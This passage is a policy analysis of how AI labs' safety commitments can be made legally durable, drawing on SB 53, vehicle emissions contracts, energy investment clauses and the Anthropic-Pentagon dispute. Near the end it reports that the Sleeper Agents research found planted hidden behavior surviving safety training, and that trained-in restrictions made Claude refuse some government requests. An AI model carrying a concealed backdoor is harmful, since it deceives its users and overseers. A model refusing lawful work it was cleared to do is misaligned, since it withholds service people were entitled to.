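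Private groups are trying to get around this limit. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other organizations prepared a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The groups allege that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm, and they ask for an injunction rather than money. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by spending its own resources to counter the practice it is challenging, so the groups have a plausible claim to standing.

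Much of the plaintiffs' evidence is the companies' own warnings. The complaint quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and an amended share filing in which Anthropic says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A lab's openness about danger can therefore help people who sue it. But leaving a material danger out of a prospectus also exposes a lab to suits under securities law, so a lab that sells shares to the public has more reason to be frank than one that remains private.

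### Following a policy that the lab can rewrite

SB 53 gives labs some reason to promise less in their frameworks. If a lab promises to pause when a model passes a certain test and then breaks that promise, it risks a fine and a lawsuit as well as its reputation. It can avoid the legal risk by amending the framework before the model passes the test, or by never making the promise.

The strength of this incentive depends on more than the small fine. Breaking a framework also creates evidence for a deception case, where penalties can be much larger, and company lawyers tend to remove promises that might be used in court. But the law also forces companies that would otherwise publish little to describe all ten subjects. I suspect the law improves the worst policies and discourages the boldest promises.

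Anthropic has responded by keeping two documents. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other regulations. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and describes the company's tiers for evaluating models. The RSP would remain the company's "voluntary safety policy", setting out what it considers best practice, even beyond what the law requires.

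In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that labs' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". Two months later, it revised the RSP to drop its general promise to pause. It did so openly and published its reasons. But because it had placed the RSP outside its compliance framework, it could treat SB 53's requirement to justify changes as not applying to that decision.

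There is an innocent reason to keep the two documents separate. Anthropic's current RSP uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, while SB 53's definition begins at 51 deaths or serious injuries. A company that combined the documents would have to meet every regulator's definitions in one text and might find it harder to revise its more experimental ideas. But anyone deciding how much to rely on one of Anthropic's promises now has to check which document contains it.

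The separation may also be less complete than Anthropic intends. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes much of the RSP fairly well. Anthropic writes that the RSP "may serve some regulatory requirements", and its transparency page lists the two documents under a single heading. An attorney general could argue that a lab can't escape the duty to follow its framework by giving part of it another name. No court is known to have ruled on this.

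Even if that argument fails, SB 53 bars materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If Anthropic wrote in the RSP that it currently screens users' requests for help with biological weapons, but it didn't, it could face a penalty. SB 53 probably doesn't require a lab to keep the promises in a voluntary policy, though, because breaking a promise doesn't show that it was false when the lab made it, unless the lab never meant to keep it. The law also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

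A legislature could correct this by setting minimum contents, as the EU code does for its four subjects, or by banning unreasonably dangerous releases, as New York's first bill did. Either change would make the law depend less on what a lab writes in its policy. It would also require officials to judge which safeguards are adequate, and much of SB 53's appeal was that it didn't require this.

### Whether Washington can remove these duties

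Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws relied mainly on lawsuits and funding threats. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, but the commission regulates communications, and its power over AI developers is doubtful. A year after the order, SB 53 remains in force, and California still sued OpenAI under the state's general laws despite the order.

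Lawsuits are a more serious threat, and companies can file them without the government's help. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI sued in December 2025 to block a different California law, which makes developers disclose their training data, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". A company could also argue that SB 53 unconstitutionally forces it to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument against a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderated certain kinds of content.

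SB 53 is probably harder to challenge in court. It lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, provided they describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. If a court struck down one provision, the rest would stand, so the whistleblower rules could remain in force without the duty to publish.

Congress has the clearest power to end these state duties. It rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in July 2025 and hasn't passed an alternative. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI safety bill. It was still the main AI safety bill before Congress in October, when Politico published a rival draft.

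Anthropic had been circulating that draft confidentially. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would preempt state AI laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety and civil rights. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would register with the department, but the draft set no licensing standards for them.

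The preemption wording could decide whether SB 53 still binds a lab to its framework. A duty to *follow* a policy isn't obviously a rule about disclosure, evaluation or incident reporting, so it might survive. But if the duty to publish disappeared, a lab could withdraw its framework and no longer have a policy to follow. Anthropic conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates had a stronger complaint about the rest of the draft, which they said would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Replacing state duties with equally firm federal ones would strengthen them, but removing them first and leaving the replacement to a later administration would expose them to the next policy shift.

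The administration could also weaken SB 53's safety duties through individual contracts, without an act of Congress. The state law gives way wherever it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If an agency insisted on terms that a lab couldn't meet while following its framework, the contract would prevail where the two conflict.

The law is more careful about federal standards for incident reports. California's emergency office can let companies follow a federal standard instead of the state's if the federal one is at least as strict. If federal officials later weaken that standard, the office must withdraw its permission, and the state's rule applies again. The same mechanism would suit a lab's own commitments.

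| What happens | SB 53 | EU AI Act | State deception law | Shareholder suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress preempts state AI disclosure laws | Mostly ends | Stands | Probably stands | Stand |
| A federal contract strictly conflicts with it | Gives way | Stands | Probably stands | Stand |
| The lab openly weakens its policy | Enforces the new text | The new text must still satisfy the Act | Protects some earlier customers at most | Rarely succeed |
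| The lab secretly breaks its policy | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | Fine of up to 3% of turnover | Penalties and court orders | Succeed mainly if the share price falls |

Legal duties in several places protect a lab's commitment only if different events would end them. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 30% chance that Congress preempts state AI laws and a 10% chance that any one state repeals its own. A duty in California alone then has a 37% chance of ending. Adding one in New York lowers the chance of losing both only to about 31%, because Congress could end both at once. If the EU has a separate 20% chance of abandoning its rules, adding a duty there lowers the chance of losing all three to about 6%. A duty that Congress cannot preempt therefore adds more protection than a second state law.

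The US government can press Brussels to soften European rules, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying other parts of the AI Act. A lab can also avoid the rules by keeping a model out of Europe. General deception laws avoid some of these problems, because Congress would find it hard to exempt AI companies from the rule against lying to customers. But these laws apply only to what a company chooses to say.

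A lab that wanted its duty to survive federal preemption could therefore make the same promise to California in a contract, as several automakers did when the federal government challenged the state's emissions rules.

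## Energy and vehicles: contracts written to outlast a change of law

The automakers signed with California because they couldn't tell which emissions rules would apply to the cars they were designing. The Clean Air Act bars states from setting their own emissions standards for new vehicles, but California may do so if the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants it a waiver, and other states may then copy its rules. In 2019 the first Trump administration was preparing to revoke the waiver for California's greenhouse gas standards and to weaken the federal ones. A company planning its 2025 models might face a single national standard or separate federal and California standards, depending on how the courts ruled.

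### The car agreements

Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW announced the outline of a deal with California in July 2019. The four companies accounted for about 30% of US vehicle sales (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *Looking Forward from California's Historic Agreement with Automakers*). Volvo Cars joined before the companies signed final contracts in August 2020. The deal called for emissions cuts of about 3.7% a year, compared with 1.5% under Trump's new federal rules and 5% under Obama's (Shepardson, *Defying Trump, California locks in vehicle emission deals with major automakers*).

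BMW's contract with the California Air Resources Board, the *Settlement Agreement* (2020), contains its own table of emissions limits, so the limits don't change when a regulation does. The limit for the smallest cars falls from 157 grams per mile in model year 2021 to 130 in model year 2026. BMW has to meet the limits on average across all the cars it sells in the United States, and has no separate duty for sales in any particular state.

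In return, California agreed not to enforce its own standards against BMW for those six model years, and thirteen other states promised the same by letter. BMW could also count each battery-electric car as two through 2024, up to a cap. CalMatters (2020) reported that the companies received an extra year to meet the greenhouse gas targets. Under the contract, if BMW falls short, money goes into a trust account, and the state must spend it on electric vehicles or other ways of cutting emissions. BMW promised not to challenge California's standards, and to oppose challenges by its trade associations where their bylaws allowed.

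Both sides were hedging. If California won in court, BMW would avoid the stricter rules, and if California lost, the state would still get most of the cuts it wanted. Keeping the promise was also fairly cheap. According to the California Air Resources Board's *Framework Agreements on Clean Cars*, the terms were consistent with each company's own production plans.

In 2019 the Justice Department nevertheless began investigating whether the deal's first four companies had broken antitrust law by agreeing on a common standard. John Elias, a lawyer in its antitrust division, told Congress the next year that the division's leaders had ordered the investigation the day after Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. The department closed the case in February 2020 without taking action.

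That August, each company signed a separate contract with the state and put its electric-car plans in a confidential appendix. The arrangement was harder to portray as a cartel because no company promised its rivals anything. The Truth About Cars' *Gas War* (2020) suggested that the emphasis on "voluntary" commitments was also meant to avoid more scrutiny from the Justice Department. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler had stayed out and backed the administration in court, though they may simply have preferred weaker rules.

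The contracts have been tested only lightly. Biden took office five months after the companies signed, and in December 2021 his EPA set stricter federal standards, so for several years federal law required at least as much as the contracts. The second Trump administration repealed all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026, and health and environmental groups are challenging the repeal, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. The contracts were in their last model year when the repeal came. None of the five companies is known to have sued to get out of its contract.

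### The Clean Truck Partnership

California tried again with heavy trucks in July 2023. Truck makers had long complained that the state gave them too little time to meet new standards, and their trade association sued over this in 2022 but later withdrew the case. In an agreement known as the Clean Truck Partnership, the state promised at least four years' notice of new requirements and three years of stability, according to the California Air Resources Board's *CARB and truck and engine manufacturers announce unprecedented partnership*. The state also agreed to align its limits on nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, with federal limits from 2027.

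The manufacturers promised to meet a list of California regulations "irrespective of the outcome of any litigation challenging the waivers". They also promised not to challenge the regulations or the waivers, or file briefs supporting anyone who did. The restrictions also covered other states that had copied California's rules. Trailer/Body Builders' *California, engine manufacturers enter Clean Truck Partnership to meet emissions goals* quotes the head of the American Trucking Associations, whose members buy the trucks, saying the government shouldn't have "strong-armed" the industry into such terms.

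On June 12, 2025, Trump signed three congressional resolutions cancelling waivers that California needed for its truck rules. In August the Justice Department sent letters telling three manufacturers to stop complying with both the rules and the partnership. The letters didn't threaten any penalty, according to a later order by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (2025).

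On August 10, Daimler Truck, International, Paccar and Volvo Group (a separate company from Volvo Cars) told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that the partnership had become unenforceable. They sued California the next day, and the federal government joined the suit on their side. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the four companies also agreed not to make certain kinds of restrictive deals with states in future, and that their trade association agreed not to negotiate another partnership like this one. An official in the FTC's Bureau of Competition said the partnership had raised "serious antitrust concerns". The federal government had therefore undone the companies' commitment and made it harder for them to make another.

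California sued the four companies for breach of contract on October 27. In California Air Resources Board's *Complaint—Contract* (2025), the state argued that money couldn't make up for the lost emissions cuts and asked the court to order the companies to sell the cleaner trucks. Failing that, it sought to recover what it had spent on rulemaking, meetings and workshops, which it put at more than $35,000. That figure was the minimum for filing in that kind of court, so the actual sum may be far larger, but it would still be small for a company that sells thousands of trucks.

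Four days later Judge Dena Coggins, a Biden appointee, blocked California from enforcing the partnership while the manufacturers' suit continued. She refused to block the underlying regulations because they weren't doing the companies any immediate harm, since California was already letting them sell trucks that met only federal standards. The partnership would have been in a similar position, but the state had sued to enforce it, which made the harm concrete.

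The lawsuit also drew attention to the partnership's weakest term, a promise to sell only zero-emission trucks in California from model year 2036. The state had never obtained a waiver for the regulation behind that promise and had separately agreed not to enforce it without one. Coggins found "serious questions" about whether federal law preempted the partnership, a lower standard than finding that the manufacturers would probably win.

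The case is still undecided. Both sides have asked for judgment without a trial, and the state made the latest filing listed in Climate Litigation Database's *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. California Air Resources Board* on June 1, 2026. California is separately challenging the three resolutions, but a judge said in February that some of its claims faced "a significant challenge", according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*. But in September, a court in Washington, DC, stopped the EPA from reclassifying six other waivers, which would have allowed Congress to cancel them too, according to California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack* (2026). If a court overturned the resolutions, California's truck waivers could return, but the 2036 promise would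 still have no waiver.

### Why the cars fared better

Much of the difference was due to timing, because the car contracts faced a hostile president for only five months and then had years of support, whereas the president and Congress both wanted to release the truck makers from their commitments. The truck makers probably also had more to gain by leaving, since zero-emission trucks were harder to sell than slightly cleaner cars. Nobody knows how the car contracts would have fared in 2025.

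The drafting also mattered, because BMW promised to meet numbers written into its contract, while the truck makers promised to meet California's regulations. The truck makers' wording helped the Justice Department argue that California was "disguising its enforcement" of preempted rules as an agreement. California offered BMW's contract as a substitute for enforcing its standards, so a court might have accepted the same argument against that contract, but no court has ruled on the question.

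The truck agreement also set no penalty for breaking it, so California had to ask for a court order telling companies which trucks to sell, which looks a lot like regulation. A payment into a trust fund would have been easier to defend as an ordinary contract remedy, though it might not have survived.

The promise to comply whatever happened in court also had a gap. Heavy Duty Trucking pointed out that the wording seemed to cover lawsuits against the waivers but not a decision by Congress to cancel them, which is how California lost them. California can reply that the companies plainly meant to comply even without the waivers.

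A lab could easily repeat these mistakes by promising California to "comply with SB 53 whatever Congress does". If Congress preempted SB 53, the state would be trying to enforce a preempted law by contract. A better contract would list the tests, safeguards and payments without referring to the statute.

### How investors protect themselves

Energy investors have dealt with changing laws for much longer, because a pipeline or a wind farm can take decades to pay for itself and can't be moved. Once a company has built one, the host government can change the terms and keep the asset, as in the time-inconsistency problem Kydland and Prescott described.

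A *stabilization clause* is a government's promise to protect a project from later changes in its own law. Some versions freeze the law that applied when the parties signed. Others let the government change the law but require it to restore the investor's expected profit, for example by lowering a royalty after raising a tax. Investors usually insist on international arbitration so that the government's own courts won't decide disputes.

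Tribunals can read these clauses narrowly. Kuwait promised the oil company Aminoil not to change its 60-year concession without its consent, but took over its operations in 1977. In 1982 a tribunal held that the clause didn't rule out nationalization with fair compensation. It thought a government could give up that power, but only expressly and probably only for a limited time. Like the truck makers' promise, the clause seemed broad but didn't clearly cover the event that occurred.

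A *change-in-law clause* is usually less ambitious. It sets out who bears the cost if the law changes and what happens to each side's duties. Britain's *contracts for difference* with renewable generators combine such a clause with a guaranteed price. For each unit of electricity,

**payment to the generator = strike price − market price**

If the strike price is £80 and the market price is £50, the generator receives another £30. If the market price rises to £100, the generator pays back £20. The other party is a government-owned company that collects the money from electricity suppliers, so the payments don't depend on an annual budget. Generators can also claim compensation for some unforeseeable changes in law, particularly those that single them out.

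After energy prices soared, Britain imposed a 45% levy on generators' exceptional revenues in January 2023 but exempted electricity sold under contracts for difference. The government had little reason to tax those generators because they were already returning money when prices were high. A contract that shares unexpected gains therefore gives the next government less reason to break it. Companies can still exploit gaps in these contracts, and several offshore wind farms delayed the start of theirs so they could sell at market prices first.

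*Grandfathering* lets a project keep the old rules if it passes a milestone before a deadline. In energy, the milestone is often the start of construction. The investor needs no contract with the government, but the legislature decides whether to offer this protection, and officials often decide what counts as starting construction.

### Spain: winning and collecting

In 2007 Spain issued a decree that offered solar plants a fixed price for 25 years and said later price revisions wouldn't apply to plants already operating. Developers built several times as much capacity as the government had planned for. Spain began cutting the payments in 2010, and in 2013 it replaced the fixed prices, including those for existing plants, with what it considered a reasonable return, about 7.4% before tax.

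Investors responded with more than fifty arbitration claims, mostly under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign energy investments. Spain won the first, brought by Charanne, in January 2016, because the tribunal held that a general decree wasn't a specific promise to the investor. The next year another tribunal awarded Eiser €128 million because Spain had changed the system drastically. A review committee annulled that award in 2020 because an arbitrator hadn't disclosed his ties to one of Eiser's experts. Other investors won too, and by 2025 the awards against Spain totaled roughly €1.5 billion before interest.

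Investors have collected very little of this. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that companies from one EU country can't use the treaty to take another EU country to arbitration. In March 2025 the European Commission decided that paying one of the awards would be illegal state aid. Investors have gone to courts in the United States, Britain and Australia in search of Spanish assets. In 2025 the holder of an award won by JGC, a Japanese company, reportedly collected about €32 million, or about 2% of the total for all the awards, from air-traffic fees that a European agency had gathered for Spain.

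A penalty in a lab's contract is also weaker if it is hard to collect. In the starting example for the condition C ≤ R + qF + H, the lab's expected penalty was 30. If winners collect only a fifth of their court awards, it falls to 6, and the promise fails, as it did when enforcement became unlikely. It would be easier to collect from a large AI company with assets in the United States than from Spain, and easier still to collect money already in escrow.

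### The 2025 tax-credit cutoffs

On July 4, 2025, Trump signed a budget law that ended tax credits for new wind and solar projects early. Projects that started construction within a year could still qualify under the older timetable. Those that started later had to be operating by the end of 2027.

Spending 5% of a project's cost had long counted as starting construction. Three days after signing the law, Trump ordered the Treasury to tighten the definition, and in August it removed the 5% option for wind and for all but small solar projects. From September 2, developers had to begin significant physical work instead. A company that had planned to qualify by buying solar panels that autumn no longer could, although Congress hadn't changed the deadline. The Treasury kept the old test for projects that had already met it.

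The same law tied the electric car credit to when the buyer acquired the car, and the rooftop solar credit to when the installation was completed. Someone who had signed a binding contract for an electric car and made a payment by September 30, 2025, could still claim the credit when the car arrived later. A homeowner who paid for solar panels in 2025 lost the credit if the installer finished in January 2026.

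If a lab wants its safeguards to stay fixed for models already in development, it has to define "in development" carefully. It might count a model as in development from the date a training run first uses a stated amount of computing power, and record that date with an outside auditor. Otherwise the lab could weaken its policy and then claim that a model it was about to release had only just entered development.

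### Stopping wind farms at sea

The Interior Department ordered Equinor to stop building Empire Wind, off New York, on April 16, 2025. Equinor said the delay cost about $50 million a week. The department lifted the order on May 19 after talks that involved New York's governor, and no court ruled on it.

In August the department stopped work on Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, which was about 80% complete. Its developers sued, and a month later Judge Royce Lamberth let them resume work. On December 22, the department suspended construction of five offshore wind farms, including both of these, citing classified findings about national security. By early February 2026 the developers of all five had won court orders letting them continue.

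These companies won because they could show heavy losses from each day's delay, and because federal agencies had already approved the projects after long reviews. The government had to give a convincing reason for changing its mind so late. But the court orders didn't compensate the companies for lost time, and they did little to help developers that held leases but hadn't started building.

### What transfers to AI labs

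Energy clauses mostly protect a company's revenue from the state. If Spain cuts a solar plant's payments, the owner loses money and has good reason to sue. A safety promise protects the public from the company, so the company may be glad to be released from it, and the people it protects usually can't sue. The truck makers are therefore a closer parallel to AI labs than the wind developers are.

A lab shouldn't copy an ordinary change-in-law clause into a safety contract. Such a clause excuses or compensates a company when the law changes, so it could release the lab from a safeguard just when the government stops requiring it. A safety contract should instead hold the lab to the safeguard even if the law no longer requires it, and to the nearest lawful substitute if the law forbids it. The clause should apply to any change in the law, whether it comes from a court, an agency, Congress or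 the president.

The British contracts suggest a way to make such a duty affordable. The lab in the earlier example would lose 46 by breaking its promise. If its rivals dropped the same safeguard after a change in the law, its cost of keeping the promise would rise from 40 to 50. But if a large customer had agreed to pay half of any increase, the lab's cost would rise only to 45, and keeping the promise would still cost less than breaking it. In return, the customer could get a discount if a later law required every lab to use the safeguard and so removed the lab's disadvantage.

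A lab's contract with a customer may also survive a change in federal law better than an agreement with a state regulator. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), frequent flyers sued the airline for changing the terms on miles they had already earned. Federal law barred states from enforcing their own laws on airline prices, routes and services. The Supreme Court rejected the passengers' claims under a state consumer law but allowed their claim for breach of contract, because the airline had taken on that duty voluntarily. If Congress preempted state AI laws in similar terms, a hospital might still be able to enforce a safeguard in its contract with a lab.

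California could also act as a customer. Courts generally give states more freedom when they buy things for their own use than when they regulate. But in 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin rule against buying from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law, because the state was using its purchases to punish them. A contract that set safeguards only for the models California itself used would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than one that covered everything a lab released.

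Physical assets are the hardest part of the energy example to apply to AI labs. Equinor could show a judge its turbines, ships and foundation schedule, and stopping would have wasted money it had already spent. A lab would face no such loss from changing a policy document, which it can rewrite in an afternoon.

Some safeguards do require large investments, though. Suppose strong security for model weights costs 30 to build and 10 to run. Before construction, a lab can save 40 by breaking its promise. Once it has built the system, it can save only 10, which is less than the 15 it would lose in reputation. Building early therefore makes the promise easier to keep, provided the lab can't sell the equipment or put it to more profitable use. This doesn't work for a promise to delay a release, because most of the cost comes at the time of the delay. For that promise, the closest equivalent to an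 early investment is money in escrow.

Labs also can't plan as far ahead as automakers. BMW could agree in 2020 to an emissions limit for 2026 because everyone knew how to measure a car's emissions, but a capability test written today may be useless in two years. A lab could instead sign two-year contracts and agree to keep the safeguards for any model trained during a contract for as long as the model is in use, even if nobody renews the contract.

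## Defense contracts: limits on how the government may use a model

Most of the promises described so far limit a lab's own conduct, but in a defense contract the lab tries to limit its customer's. A lab that tells the public the military won't use its model to choose human targets depends on the Pentagon to keep that promise. The Pentagon is harder to hold to a contract than a private customer because federal law lets it end the contract almost at will.

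### Leaving, changing and refusing

Most federal contracts let the government cancel whenever it decides that doing so is in its interest, a right called *termination for convenience*. Suppose a lab agrees to supply a model for $100 million, which will cost the lab $60 million, and the customer cancels halfway through. A private customer would owe $50 million for the first half, and usually another $20 million for the profit the lab lost on the second. The government would owe the $50 million and reasonable wind-down costs, but none of the lost profit.

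Courts intervene in a contract termination only if officials acted in bad faith or clearly abused their discretion, which contractors can rarely prove. In 1963 a federal court even read a termination clause into an Army housing contract that didn't contain one.

The *changes clause* in many federal contracts lets a government official order changes within the general scope of the work. The contractor must make the changes and can claim any extra cost afterwards. But under the standard terms for commercial products, which usually cover software, both sides must agree to a change in writing, so officials can't normally delete a limit on how the government may use a commercial model on their own. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", a more flexible type of agreement that doesn't automatically include the standard clauses, so its terms depended even more on what the two sides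 had negotiated.

The government can also change the law that affects a contract. Under the *sovereign acts doctrine*, it isn't liable as a contractor for public and general acts it performs as a government. After the First World War, a dealer named Horowitz bought silk from the Army, which promised to ship it promptly. The federal railroad administration then stopped freight shipments of silk, and the price fell while he waited. The Supreme Court held in 1925 that the government owed him nothing. The doctrine protects the government less when it changes the law mainly to escape its own contracts, as in the later savings-bank case *Winstar*.

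A supplier can usually refuse new terms, but it can't make the government keep buying. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government may choose its suppliers and set the terms on which it will buy. If a lab and the Pentagon couldn't agree on terms, they would ordinarily stop doing business with each other.

The main exception is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require a company to accept priority orders. Under the regulations, a company may refuse a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale". A lab could argue that its usage policy is such a term, but no known court ruling settles whether the government could use the act to remove a limit from an AI model.

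### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, made a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's work was looser than its commercial one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

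These two prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. The prohibitions caused no trouble for a long time. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

That changed in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a contract "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

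In a January 9, 2026 memo, Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier by instructing officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Such a term lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, without limits set by the developer.

Dario Amodei gave a different reason for each prohibition in his emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to wage lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law hadn't been written to address. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

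At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to keep using and the second that the government needed it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

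The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He made the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4.

The same day, Michael told Amodei in an email about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had written the memo describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. The Pentagon's chief information officer nevertheless ordered officials that week to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

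### Two statutes and two courts

A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that excludes a supplier's products from government systems or contracts on security grounds. The Pentagon had used two statutes to designate Anthropic, so the company had to bring two separate challenges. It filed both on March 9.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
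| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data theft or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Other measures at issue | Trump's ban across government and Hegseth's boycott by contractors | None beyond the exclusion itself |
| Ruling on the merits | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by two votes to one, September 25 |

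Judge Rita Lin blocked all three measures in the California case on March 26. Her opinion, the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, says they would have barred the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, and barred a company that used Claude in a customer service chatbot from being a defense contractor. The government had never before applied the designation to an American company.

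In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, so a supplier that openly insists on a contract term, even stubbornly, doesn't become a potential saboteur. The government's entire rationale was Michael's four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. The government later dropped that claim. Anthropic had shown that it couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

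Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Michael had written that the risk rose as the company behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's fear was hard to believe because the government had threatened to compel Anthropic's services, kept negotiating after the designation, and later discussed working with the company on Mythos.

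The process was also poor. Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand, and the required risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence.

Anthropic lost its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Her ruling protected Anthropic from the punishment, but it couldn't make the Pentagon accept the two prohibitions.

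In the Washington case, by contrast, the federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

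In the D.C. Circuit's September decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed.

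Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. The Pentagon had promptly notified Anthropic of the exclusion and then given the company a fair chance to contest it. In his view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation.

The judges disagreed partly because the statutes are worded differently. A law about what "any person" might do to "manipulate" a product is easier to apply to an open, well-meaning supplier than a law about an adversary. But the judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Katsas's account fits the fact that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and the Pentagon acted against it only after it refused the term. His account fits less well with the government's statement to Lin that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights, because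 accepting the term wouldn't have removed that risk.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). Until then, the Pentagon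 can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

### Who decides how the military uses a model

The government has a good argument even if Anthropic isn't malicious. Commanders plan around equipment they expect to work, but an AI developer shapes how its model responds to situations nobody has tested, and it regularly trains a replacement. Even the developer can't fully explain the model's behavior. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Anthropic's own researchers, showed that a hidden behavior planted in a model could survive the usual safety training, so a buyer's tests might miss one.

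If the developer has firm views about which uses are wrong, a commander must consider that the next version of the model might refuse an order. Replacing a model takes time, which matters more to an army at war than to an office. The Pentagon, for example, gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. Ending one contract also leaves the model in products that other contractors supply.

The other part of the government's case is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but the public doesn't elect Anthropic's board. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company can't expect to become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". If Anthropic can set limits, so can every other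 supplier, and some will have worse reasons. For example, a company with factories in China might refuse to support the defense of Taiwan.

Anthropic replied that it had never tried to make military decisions. It said it had excluded two uses from what it sold, and that the Pentagon could buy those elsewhere. *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate their terms, and that Anthropic has "never challenged that fundamental prerogative". The company also said that its deployed models were static, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model and decided whether to install it.

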